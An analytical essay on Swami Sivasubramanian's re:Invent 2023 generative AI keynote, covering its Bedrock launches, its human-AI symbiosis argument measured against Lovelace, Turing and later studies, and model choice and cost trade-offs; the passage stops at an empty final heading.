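# Swami Sivasubramanian's re:Invent 2023 keynote on generative AI and responsible use

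## What the keynote said and what it announced

Swami Sivasubramanian gave a keynote on generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or computer code on request, at re:Invent in Las Vegas on 29 November 2023. He was then vice president of data and AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon business that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. AWS describes re:Invent, an annual event, as a learning conference for the global cloud computing community. The 2023 conference ran from 27 November to 1 December.

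Amazon (2023) kept a dated live blog of the week's keynotes. Peter DeSantis, who ran AWS's utility computing, opened on Monday night. Adam Selipsky, AWS's chief executive, spoke on Tuesday 28 November, Sivasubramanian on Wednesday, and Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, on Thursday. Press reports agree on the Wednesday date. Crouse (2023), in *AWS re:Invent*, gave Sivasubramanian's title as vice president of databases, analytics and machine learning, but AWS's own pages from that week have "data and AI".

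### The argument

Sivasubramanian's thesis was that data, generative AI and people each make the others more useful. He spoke of "a beneficial relationship between data, generative AI and humans" (SiliconANGLE, *AWS unveils new tools and services for ‘supernova’ of generative AI*, 2023). He repeatedly called this relationship symbiosis, a term borrowed from biology, where it describes different species living together and benefiting from one another.

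Huge collections of data made foundation models possible. These are large AI models that their developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models in turn make it easier for a company to organise and search its data. People supply the ideas and the instructions, a point Sivasubramanian supported by drawing on the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. M+E Daily's *AWS Execs Tout Latest AI Innovations, Predict Continued GenAI Advances at Re:Invent*, which has the longest quotations from the talk, includes his prediction that our relationship with technology will shift "towards one of intelligence augmentation", meaning machines that extend human thinking.

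Most of the keynote dealt with the link between data and models, which is unsurprising because AWS sells databases as well as AI.

He then named four things that anyone building a generative AI application needs. The training company Cloud Academy (2023) listed them in a recap the same day:

- access to a variety of foundation models
- a private environment in which to use one's own data
- easy tools for building and deploying applications
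- computing infrastructure designed for machine learning

ITPro's live blog *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) calls the same four "key ingredients", and Computer Weekly's *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) calls them "cornerstones". The reports differ slightly on the private environment, which Computer Weekly describes as a place to run the models and the others describe as a place to use the data.

A company that builds on somebody else's model does need the model, data, tools and computers on the list. AWS sells something for each, but any large cloud provider could match all four with its own products, so the list does little to show why a customer should choose AWS. It also leaves out testing a model's answers and blocking harmful ones, although AWS launched products for both that week.

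Sivasubramanian sorted AWS's products into three layers, as Selipsky had done on Tuesday. The bottom layer, infrastructure, consists of the chips that train and run models, along with Amazon SageMaker, a service for building, training and deploying machine learning models. The middle layer is Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers use foundation models from several companies through a single API (an application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another) while AWS manages the machines. The top layer consists of finished applications for people who write no code. The newest of these was Amazon Q, a workplace assistant that Selipsky had launched the day before.

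Sivasubramanian told the audience that customers might need some or all of the layers at different points. The division mostly helps show who each launch was for. A firm that trains its own models would use the bottom layer, one that wants to build on Claude or Llama would use Bedrock, and a sales department that only wants an assistant would need neither.

### The talk in order

The chapter list AWS published with its recording places the welcome at 1:20, Lovelace at 3:45 and the three-way symbiosis at 7:30. Sivasubramanian had reached Bedrock by 10:20, and the rest of the keynote was mainly product news.

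The first launch, at 12:58, was Claude 2.1, a large language model (a foundation model that works with text) from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had released it the week before, and Bedrock customers could now use it. They could give it up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In its press release, Amazon repeated Anthropic's report that the model made half as many false statements as its predecessor. Amazon was then investing up to $4 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial stake in the model it presented first in a talk about freedom of choice. Llama 2 70B followed about a minute later. It is a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Bedrock already offered the smaller 13-billion-parameter version.

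Sivasubramanian then turned to AWS's own models. At 17:45 he introduced Titan Multimodal Embeddings, which turns text and images into embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find items with similar meanings. At 19:50 he introduced Titan Image Generator, which makes and edits images from written instructions. AWS made it available in preview, for customers to try before its general release. Every image it makes carries an invisible watermark that software can use to identify it as AI-made.

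The first guest, at 25:00, was Nhung Ho, vice president of AI at the financial software company Intuit. (AWS's chapter list gives her name as "Chung Ho".) She described SageMaker as the base on which Intuit's machine learning developers build and release their work.

The chapter "Data is your Differentiator" begins at 34:20. It argued that rival companies can all rent the same models, so a firm's data sets its application apart. Sivasubramanian described two ways to use that data. Fine-tuning further trains a copy of a model on the customer's examples. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model unchanged. Software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. An imaginary home-improvement app combined these pieces. A user would describe a project in plain language and get back the steps, the materials, pictures of the result, and product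 suggestions with reviews and prices.

Sivasubramanian then announced help for companies that want something more specialised. At 44:30 he introduced a programme in which AWS experts help customers adapt Claude to their own needs. At 48:55 he introduced SageMaker HyperPod, which splits the training of a large model across many chips and saves its progress in case one fails. AWS said it cuts training time by up to 40%. Aravind Srinivas, co-founder and chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, took the stage at 51:16 and said that HyperPod had made it easier for Perplexity to create its own language models, and that the company combined several models in one product.

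The next part of the talk, on databases, is the densest, and most of its launches mainly interest database engineers. Sivasubramanian said a company's data foundation should be comprehensive, integrated and governed. Data governance means the rules and tools that control who may find, use and share an organisation's data. The launch most relevant to governance was AWS Clean Rooms ML (1:11:45), a preview service that lets companies work with partners on machine learning models without handing over their raw records.

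Rob Francis, chief technology officer of Booking.com, then presented the AI Trip Planner at 1:13:00, a chat tool that draws on years of guest reviews. According to Amazon's live blog, SageMaker powered the planner's retrieval, and Booking.com was only beginning to experiment with Bedrock and Titan. Intuit's praise, as Amazon reported it, was also for SageMaker. These examples are decent evidence that large firms ran serious AI work on AWS, but weaker evidence for Bedrock, the talk's central product.

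After two additions to Amazon Q for people who work with data and a demonstration by AWS's Shannon Kalisky, the keynote turned to people. At 1:33:30 begins the story of Hurone AI, a start-up that uses Bedrock to help doctors in several African countries keep in touch with distant cancer patients. Amazon's live blog also reports that two Toyota employees, Brian Kursar and Ashley Parks, explained how the carmaker handles vehicle sensor data, though AWS's chapter list has no entry for them.

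The last launch, at 1:45:00, was Model Evaluation, a Bedrock feature that compares models using automatic tests or human reviewers. According to ITPro, Sivasubramanian used it to argue that human input would remain "a critical component" of developing with generative AI. The conclusion started at 1:50:23.

Judging by the timings, safeguards were a minor part of the keynote. AWS's blurb for the video nonetheless presents responsible AI, its term for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and the like, as something the keynote emphasised. About 59 of the first 110 minutes fall between "Data is your Differentiator" and the Hurone story, including guests and training hardware. A fuller chapter list, which AWS wrote for YouTube and Video Highlight's *AWS re:Invent 2023* reproduces, gives the watermark its own 35-second chapter. Model Evaluation gets less than a minute and a half before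 the talk moves on to job skills. Speakers may well have touched on safeguards elsewhere.

### Who announced Guardrails

Selipsky announced the week's main safety product, Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, the day before Sivasubramanian's keynote, though some accounts credit Sivasubramanian. The feature checks users' prompts and models' responses against rules the customer sets. CRN's *AWS’ New AI Security ‘A Huge Confidence Boost’ For GenAI Customer Adoption* (2023) quotes Selipsky telling the Tuesday audience, "Today, we're announcing Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock." AWS's *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023) is dated 28 November. ITPro's reporter watched Selipsky launch the feature, and SiliconANGLE's *New customization and management tools rolled out for AWS’ Bedrock AI service* (2023) reported it that afternoon.

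| Launch | Announced by | Date | Status that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock | Selipsky | 28 November | Preview |
| Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock (automates RAG) | Selipsky | 28 November | Generally available |
| Agents for Amazon Bedrock (carries out multi-step tasks) | Selipsky | 28 November | Generally available |
| Claude 2.1 in Bedrock | Sivasubramanian | 29 November | Generally available |
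| Llama 2 70B in Bedrock | Sivasubramanian | 29 November | Generally available |
| Titan Image Generator, with watermark | Sivasubramanian | 29 November | Preview |
| AWS Clean Rooms ML | Sivasubramanian | 29 November | Preview |
| Model Evaluation on Amazon Bedrock | Sivasubramanian | 29 November | Preview |

Guardrails, the watermarked image generator and Model Evaluation were all still in preview in November 2023. Agents was generally available, but AWS has since renamed it "Bedrock Agents Classic" and closed it to new customers from 30 July 2026.

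The confusion probably began with Amazon's press release, which presents the new models, Model Evaluation, Guardrails, Agents and Knowledge Bases as one set of Bedrock news and quotes Sivasubramanian as the only AWS executive. The release almost certainly went out on 29 November, the day of his keynote. It describes Llama 2 70B as newly available, and the AWS news blog dates that addition to 29 November. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Bedrock receives new AI evaluation tool and more foundation models* (2023), which reports Claude 2.1 and Model Evaluation, has the same date. A journalist reading the release that day could therefore have found Guardrails among the things AWS "today announced".

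At least one seems to have done so. *AWS Augments Amazon Bedrock With New Features, Titan Models, Agents* (2023), on the news site Voicebot, repeats the release's quotation and says Sivasubramanian unveiled the whole package, including Guardrails. It also misattributes Claude 2.1 to AI21 Labs. Amazon's live blog similarly grouped Guardrails, Model Evaluation and the watermark in one post on responsible AI that Wednesday afternoon, though it dated them only to "this week".

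It helps to distinguish three kinds of record. The first is the recording of what Sivasubramanian said, along with press reports that quote parts of it with small variations. On the need for choice, M+E Daily reports him saying that no one model will "rule the world", while Cloud Academy has "rule them all". The second is what AWS wrote that week, including the quotation in the press release, which is not evidence of what he told the audience. The third is other people's summaries, some of them automatic. Video Highlight's summary misnames Amazon Q as "Amazon MQ" and HyperPod as "Hyper Bot", so it is useful for little more than finding leads.

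It is less certain whether Sivasubramanian mentioned Guardrails on stage. AWS's chapter list has no entry for it, although the list uses the word "Reinforce" to mark his return to Knowledge Bases, which also launched on Tuesday. ITPro's running account of the talk and Cloud Academy's list of main announcements don't mention Guardrails either. But Agents also has no chapter, and according to Video Highlight's summary, he discussed it at some length. The lists could therefore have left out a passing reference to Guardrails, and only the recording can settle whether he made one.

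## People as the source of creativity

Sivasubramanian gave people the leading role in his three-way partnership and used history to support this. Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She saw that such a machine could work on symbols as well as numbers and might even compose music, but she held that it could not originate anything. Sivasubramanian based the division of labour in his "intelligence augmentation" on this view, leaving ideas and judgement to people. He said more bluntly in an interview for TechRadar's *This truly is a golden era* that "we as humans are the ones creating these ideas!"

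A good practical version of this argument is that a company renting a language model still has to decide which problem is worth solving, and somebody has to notice when the answers are poor. In the same interview, Sivasubramanian said that companies would set themselves apart by how they put "humans in the loop" to make models work for particular uses.

### Two pictures from nature

Sivasubramanian opened by comparing the relationship between people and generative AI to that between the remora and the whale shark. The training company Pluralsight explained in *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) that the remora, a small fish, cleans the shark and keeps it healthy, while the shark protects it from predators. Likewise, people bring creativity to generative AI and gain productivity from it.

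Late in the talk, according to an unofficial summary, *[EN] re:Invent 2023*, Sivasubramanian illustrated the partnership of data, AI and people with the Virola tree, the toucan and a large rodent called the agouti, all from the rainforest of Panama. Toucans eat the tree's fruit and drop the seeds some distance away. Agoutis bury some of those seeds to eat later, and the ones they leave behind can grow into new trees. According to the summary, people contribute to the partnership by generating the data that makes AI possible, finding the use cases and leading the development of applications, and giving feedback, for instance as human reviewers in Model Evaluation.

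The data part of the analogy is the weakest, because many of the people whose writing trained the foundation models never agreed to a partnership and got nothing directly in return. Neither analogy has an animal in charge either; the toucan, for example, does not lead the agouti. The analogies can therefore illustrate mutual benefit, but they do not support the "human-led" part of the thesis, which rests on Lovelace.

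### What Lovelace wrote

Amazon's recap of the keynote dates Ada Lovelace's ideas to the 1880s, some thirty years after her death. She published them in 1843, as notes to her translation of the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea's article on Babbage's engine.

In Note A of *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace wrote that the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if the relations between pitched sounds could be put into a form it could process. But in Note G, she wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

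Sivasubramanian made Lovelace sound more emphatic than she was. Computer Weekly quotes him saying that she "understood the symbiotic fusion point from the start", and according to the unofficial summary, he credited her with the view that true creativity comes only from humans. She wrote neither in Note G. She warned readers there against exaggerated ideas of one particular machine, and in the same paragraph she warned against undervaluing it once the excitement had passed.

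In 1843, Ada Lovelace described something close to intelligence augmentation, which would have helped Sivasubramanian's argument. She thought that preparing formulae for the Analytical Engine would force mathematicians to rearrange what they knew, and that this would give them new insight into mathematics itself.

Ada Lovelace's denial that the Analytical Engine could originate anything fits that machine better than it fits a modern one. Punched cards specified the engine's operations and their order. Nobody writes out the steps by which a large language model answers a question. Its developers choose the training data and the training procedure, and the model's abilities emerge from these, sometimes surprising the developers.

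### Turing's reply and Licklider's forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the best-known answer to Ada Lovelace. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* took up "Lady Lovelace's objection" as one of several arguments against thinking machines. To the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new, Turing replied by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. He then considered the version in which a machine can never take us by surprise, and reported that machines frequently surprised him. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every rule in a program and still be unable to predict what it will produce.

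Turing conceded that a critic could credit the surprise to the human who feels it rather than the machine, but he replied that the same applies to surprises from a person or a book. He also thought Lovelace had little reason to expect more from the engine she knew, and he went on to propose machines that learn as a child does.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider applied the word "symbiosis" to people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He compared their partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the answer within seconds. He argued that computers should take over that work while people set the goals, formulated the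 hypotheses and judged the results.

Licklider's division of labour is close to Sivasubramanian's, with the large difference that Licklider expected his to end. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be doing significant military thinking by themselves by 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Sivasubramanian presented the partnership as growing stronger over time and gave no sign of expecting it to end.

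### Three claims in one

The keynote moves between three claims that need different kinds of support:

- Machines cannot originate ideas.
- People and machines do better together than either does alone.
- People should stay in charge.

Experiments and examples can test the claims about originality and teamwork, at least task by task. The claim about authority concerns who ought to decide, so it could hold even if machines turn out to be original. A hospital's board oversees surgeons whose work no board member could do, because the board is responsible for the hospital. People have similar reasons to keep authority over inventive machines, since they live with the consequences and the law can hold them responsible. The machines' inventiveness arguably strengthens the case for human authority, because nobody can list in advance what they will come up with.

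Authority requires some ability to tell good work from bad, or someone trustworthy to ask, but it doesn't require being the more creative partner. Sivasubramanian based his argument for people's place on what machines lack. His conclusion is sound, but the next model could overturn that premise.

### Can a machine originate anything?

In October 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, overturned two long-standing beliefs in theoretical computer science about how fast any method can solve certain problems. The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and a clever method does this in about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers widely believed that no method could lower either exponent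 by any fixed amount.

*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity, reprints a note that one of them had drafted two years earlier. The note's author had no proof of the 3SUM hypothesis but believed it because many people had tried and failed to beat the known method, and because the author's own judgement agreed. Each problem had 15 to 20 others whose status depended on it.

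Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* and credited Claude with discovering the algorithm. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps before overheads, so the result matters for theory but not for software.

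A defender of Lovelace can point to much human work surrounding the discovery. People posed the problems and proved the reductions that turn both into a search for triangles in a network, which Claude's algorithm then solves. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) traces the algorithm's central step to modifications of techniques from 1981 and 1982. Vassilevska Williams had suggested the same approach to her students years before, and one of them had tried it on a few cases without success. After seeing the proof, she and Alman simplified it, removed its dependence on random choices and strengthened the result. Chan and colleagues then found a different 3SUM algorithm whose whole solution takes about five pages.

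All of this is true of most human mathematics too. Mathematicians inherit their problems and adapt old techniques, and colleagues tidy up their work afterwards. Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not anticipate "any analytical relations or truths", but the model did so when it found the step that specialists had looked for and missed.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published on 27 October 2026, refuted another widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The problem 3-SAT asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that the exponent must grow in proportion to n. An internal research version of Claude found a method whose exponent grows more slowly. The proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every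 step. The site that hosts the paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts".

So the claim that machines cannot originate ideas is false in general, though it was a fairer description of the products Sivasubramanian was selling in 2023. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. There is no such test for a new shop idea or a novel, so originality is harder to judge there. But the label on the 3-SAT paper is more troubling for his view of people as the source of creativity, because it describes a result that people can trust without yet fully understanding it.

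### Do people and machines do better together?

The answer depends on the comparison. An AI system can make a person better without the pair being better than the AI system alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. Combining the two helped when the person was better at the task than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used systems far weaker than today's, so the averages are out of date,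 but this last pattern still deserves attention as AI outperforms people at more tasks.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest workplace tests of AI assistance. The researchers gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product-development problems and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. On average, adding the assistant improved a person's score at least as much as adding a human colleague. Pairs with AI also produced more of the very best solutions. This is good evidence for augmentation, but the study didn't test the AI working alone, so it leaves open how much the people added.

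*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2026) did include that comparison, and people using the models did worse than the models alone. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about illness. When the researchers fed the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using its usual methods. Users often left out important details or failed to act on correct suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions, but part of the problem was the conversation rather than the models' knowledge.

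"Better together" is thus a reasonable assumption for a person deciding whether to use AI, but a much weaker argument for adding a person to a system that already works well. The 3SUM proof shows that the right people can still add something, though Alman and Vassilevska Williams are leading experts on that kind of problem. Keeping people in charge may be worthwhile even where a human check makes the result worse, but the symbiosis thesis, in which everybody gains, doesn't account for that trade-off.

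### Jobs and reskilling

Sivasubramanian said that some tasks would become obsolete, but that AI would also create new roles, and "soft" skills such as creativity, ethics and adaptability would become more valuable. According to Cloud Academy, he cited a World Economic Forum survey in which nearly 75% of companies expected to adopt AI by 2027. He called the change a "reskilling revolution" and pointed to AWS's scholarships and more than 100 AI and machine learning courses.

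Employers broadly agree about the skills. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, they ranked creative thinking and flexibility among the skills growing in importance, and expected 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones by 2030. These are only the expectations of the people doing the hiring.

Evidence from payroll and tax records is more mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from the largest US payroll company and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated where AI mainly automates work rather than assists workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard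 (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, so they can't rule out later effects.

Both findings are compatible with "some tasks disappear". But the American one raises doubts about the reskilling message, because young workers have the most recent training and, presumably, the most room to adapt. Amazon's own chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. The company then announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts that October and 16,000 more in January 2026, although Jassy attributed the October round to culture rather than AI.

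The advice to cultivate creativity also relies on the claim that machines lack it. If machines are creative, creative skill may still be valuable, but so may knowing a customer personally or being accountable for a decision.

### Agents as customers

Three years after the keynote, AWS described its market differently, counting AI agents as customers. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Before re:Invent 2026, Matt Garman, who now runs AWS, told John Furrier in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (2026), "We think about agents as the customers". He also called them the "super users" of the cloud. *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* (Hof, 2026) treated the same idea as the theme of the week.

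Furrier gives the example of data analysis. A human analyst runs a query, studies the result and decides what to look at next. An agent can split the job into thousands of queries, run them at once, find the gaps in the results and start further work to fill them. Deciding what to investigate next was the analyst's contribution, and it is close to what Sivasubramanian meant when he said people identify the use cases. An agent that checks its own results also supplies some of the feedback that people used to give.

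Calling agents "customers" is partly a figure of speech, because agents have no money and a company still chooses the supplier and pays the bill. AWS also announced Greenlight, a service for checking mathematically that agents obey specific rules, which suggests that AWS expects some customers to want people to set limits.

Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, was still defending the human role. WeAreDevelopers' *Staying Curious in an AI World* (2026) describes his view that AI won't replace engineers, but that they must become architects of whole systems. TMTPost's *Werner Vogels谈亚马逊的AI理念* (2026) summarizes his position that companies must constrain agents and people must keep the final judgement.

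This is a narrower role than the one Sivasubramanian described in 2023, in which people led because the ideas were theirs. In the 2026 version, they lead because they set the limits and make the final decisions. That reason holds up better when machines can have ideas of their own, but it also demands more of people. Licklider used the phrase "humanly extended machines" for systems in which people remain mainly to do what engineers could not automate, and he did not count those as symbiosis. A reviewer who approves an agent's work without the time or knowledge to assess it would be in much the same position as the people in those systems.

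## Model choice and control of company data

In the keynote, Sivasubramanian left the choice of model entirely to people. He said that no one model would rule the world. According to M+E Daily, his reasons were that customers need "different models at different points for different use cases" and that models would keep changing at unprecedented speed. He told TechRadar that many customers also wanted to avoid being locked into a single provider.

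### The case for choice

Models differ in ability, price and speed, and in 2023 they also differed in legal protection and in whether customers could fine-tune them. Amazon promised to cover customers against copyright claims over its own Titan models once these were generally available. Customers could fine-tune Titan, Llama 2 and Cohere's Command on Bedrock, but not yet Claude. A company that needed the legal protection or its own fine-tuned copy could sensibly have picked a weaker model.

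Better evidence came on 1 December 2026, when Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an "open-weight" model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and published the scores of 13 models on 12 benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Ergo scored 74.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On Terminal-Bench Science, however, Ergo scored 21.3% and Opus 61.2%. A company that chose Ergo for its coding could therefore get much worse results than it expected on scientific work.

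In the same table, an Anthropic model has or shares the top score on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, which weakens the argument for buying from several companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the top score on the other benchmark, DeepSWE. No single Anthropic model is best at everything, since Claude Fable 5.2 is better than Opus at very long tasks and worse at ordinary coding tasks. But a customer with unlimited money could buy only from Anthropic and lose very little performance. The main reason to buy from other companies as well is now price. SiliconANGLE's *Fast-moving and disruptive* (2024) reported that pressure to control costs was already among the themes of Sivasubramanian's next re:Invent keynote, in December 2024.

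Sivasubramanian's point about the speed of change has held up best. On Amazon's private coding test, Opus 4.8 solved 40.8% of the tasks, and Opus 5.5, from the next generation, solved 85.3%. Anyone who had built a product around the older model would have wanted to switch.

Amazon said in 2023 that Bedrock made switching between models as easy as an API call. The software connection is that easy to change, but the prompts may need rewriting. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the Java developer Adam Bien describes running the same podcast-summarising agent once on Ergo and once on Opus. His prompt included an example of the format he wanted, with short topics on separate lines. Opus followed the example, while Ergo wrote longer clauses with anecdotes.

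### How Model Evaluation works

According to Amazon, comparing models properly used to take days of finding benchmarks and setting up tools. Model Evaluation lets customers compare them in Bedrock's control panel. They pick the models and a task, such as answering questions or summarising documents, and then choose automatic tests or human review.

For an automatic test, the customer chooses criteria and either uploads its own questions or uses a public set. Accuracy measures how well the answers match known correct ones. Robustness measures how much worse the answers get when software makes small changes to the questions, such as adding typos. Toxicity measures how much insulting or hateful language the model produces.

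Brand voice can't be checked against a correct answer, so people have to judge it. In a human review, the customer defines criteria such as relevance, style and brand voice, and either its own staff or reviewers supplied by AWS rate the responses. Bedrock then produces a report on how each model did on each criterion. A bank might learn that one model is more accurate and another sounds more like the bank, and it would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for style.

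The report can only be as good as the questions. Public test sets are a particular risk because their questions may have been in a model's training data, so a high score can reflect memorized answers. For this reason, Amazon built its 2026 coding test from tasks it had kept out of training.

In December 2024, AWS added an option to Model Evaluation that uses a language model as the judge. This is much cheaper than hiring reviewers, and the judge can apply criteria, such as helpfulness, that a word-matching program cannot. But model judges make mistakes, and they tend to give higher scores to long answers and answers that resemble their own, so a company still needs people to check a sample of the verdicts. The change is also awkward for Sivasubramanian because it lets companies do much of the evaluation without people, and a year earlier he had used Model Evaluation as an example of why human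 input would remain critical.

Agents need a different kind of test because an agent can do something harmful on the way to the right answer. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announces AgentCore Evaluations, which helps developers assess an agent's quality based on its behaviour.

### A worked example

Amazon's 2026 coding test shows how much the choice of model can matter. Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks at the first attempt and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. The tasks came from Amazon's own businesses, from retail to chip design. Amazon ran the test itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate its own loss.

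Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes a task. AWS compared it with Opus in a blog post. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that AWS said Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast at a tenth of the cost, which puts Opus at roughly $14 and 50 minutes a task.

The tenfold ratio appears to compare the average bill per task, whether or not the model solved it. List prices differ by less. Bien gives Bedrock's prices per million tokens as $4 for input and $20 for output with Opus, against $1 and $3 with Ergo, so Opus costs four times as much for input and nearly seven times as much for output. The rest of the gap must come from how many tokens each model used, or from what AWS charges for storing and reusing text between steps.

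If Ergo costs one unit a task and Opus ten, the options compare as follows:

| Approach | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo only | 1 | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Opus 5.5 only | 10 | 85.3% | 11.7 |
| Ergo first, Opus for the failures | 4.5 | at least 85.3% | at most 5.2 |

In the combined approach, Ergo costs one unit per task, and the 34.6% of tasks it fails cost another ten each, so the average cost is 1 + 0.346 × 10, or about 4.5 units per task. The share solved can't drop below 85.3%, because Opus attempts every task Ergo fails, and it is higher if Ergo solves some tasks that Opus would fail. The average time would be about 32 minutes.

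The combination is cheaper than using Opus for everything whenever Opus costs more than about 1.5 times as much as Ergo, so it doesn't depend on a tenfold gap. In Bien's single run, Opus cost three to five times as much. At that ratio, the combination would cost 2.0 to 2.7 units a task, compared with three to five for Opus alone.

This assumes that someone can spot the failures reliably and at no cost. If an engineer has to check every result at $10 a check, sending everything to Opus costs about $24 a task. Trying Ergo first costs about $20, including a second check on the tasks Ergo fails, so the saving shrinks from 55% to less than a fifth. Once a check costs more than about $23, sending everything to Opus is cheaper. If the engineer missed one in five of Ergo's failures, about 7% of all tasks would go out with undetected errors. The Rundown AI sensibly advises teams to compare the cost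 of an accepted result, including retries and human review.

Mixing models is most useful for work that can be tested easily and reliably, such as code that already has a good set of automatic checks. It is less useful for speeches or legal opinions, which have no such test.

Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, that speed also matters because agents generate, test and refine their work in loops, so a faster model can tackle harder problems in the same time. That is plausible, but speed didn't close the gap on Amazon's hardest test, which covers very long tasks. Ergo solved 20.5% of them and Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reported that Peter DeSantis told the re:Invent audience Ergo was "close" to the latest closed models, a description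 that is fair for some kinds of work but generous for long tasks.

### Choosing from one catalogue

Bedrock's customers can choose only from the models AWS sells, which limits the freedom of choice Sivasubramanian advertised. In November 2023, those models came from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Stability AI and Amazon. Bedrock did not offer OpenAI's models, including those behind ChatGPT.

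Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, one of the suppliers. It had committed $4 billion at the time of the keynote and $8 billion by November 2024. When a Bedrock customer picks Anthropic's Claude, Amazon benefits as the seller and may also benefit as an investor.

Bedrock also sells models from Anthropic's competitors, and far more of them than it used to. At re:Invent 2026, Matt Garman announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber was coming to Bedrock, according to the Japanese news site クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026). Gillin says the service has more than 100 open-weight models. Amazon told Fried that it would keep offering other companies' models alongside Ergo. A customer who suspects Amazon of favouring Anthropic can test the alternatives on its own questions, so the conflict of interest looks manageable.

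Sivasubramanian's answer to lock-in addressed dependence on the companies that make models, but not dependence on AWS itself, which is harder to resolve. Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) argues in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* that AWS wants to become the foundation for autonomous work, "including work powered by somebody else's model". A company that has built its rules, data connections and spending controls on AWS may be able to change models in a week, but moving to another cloud would take much longer.

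Open weights weaken this objection, at least for the model. A customer can download Ergo and run it on its own machines. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, lists nine providers that already sell access to it, the cheapest at 10% below AWS's price. However, the licence requires a company with more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months to make a separate agreement with Amazon before it can sell Ergo as a service. Llama 2 gave Bedrock's customers a similar option in 2023, but Ergo is much closer to the best models of its day than Llama 2 was.

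### Company data as the advantage

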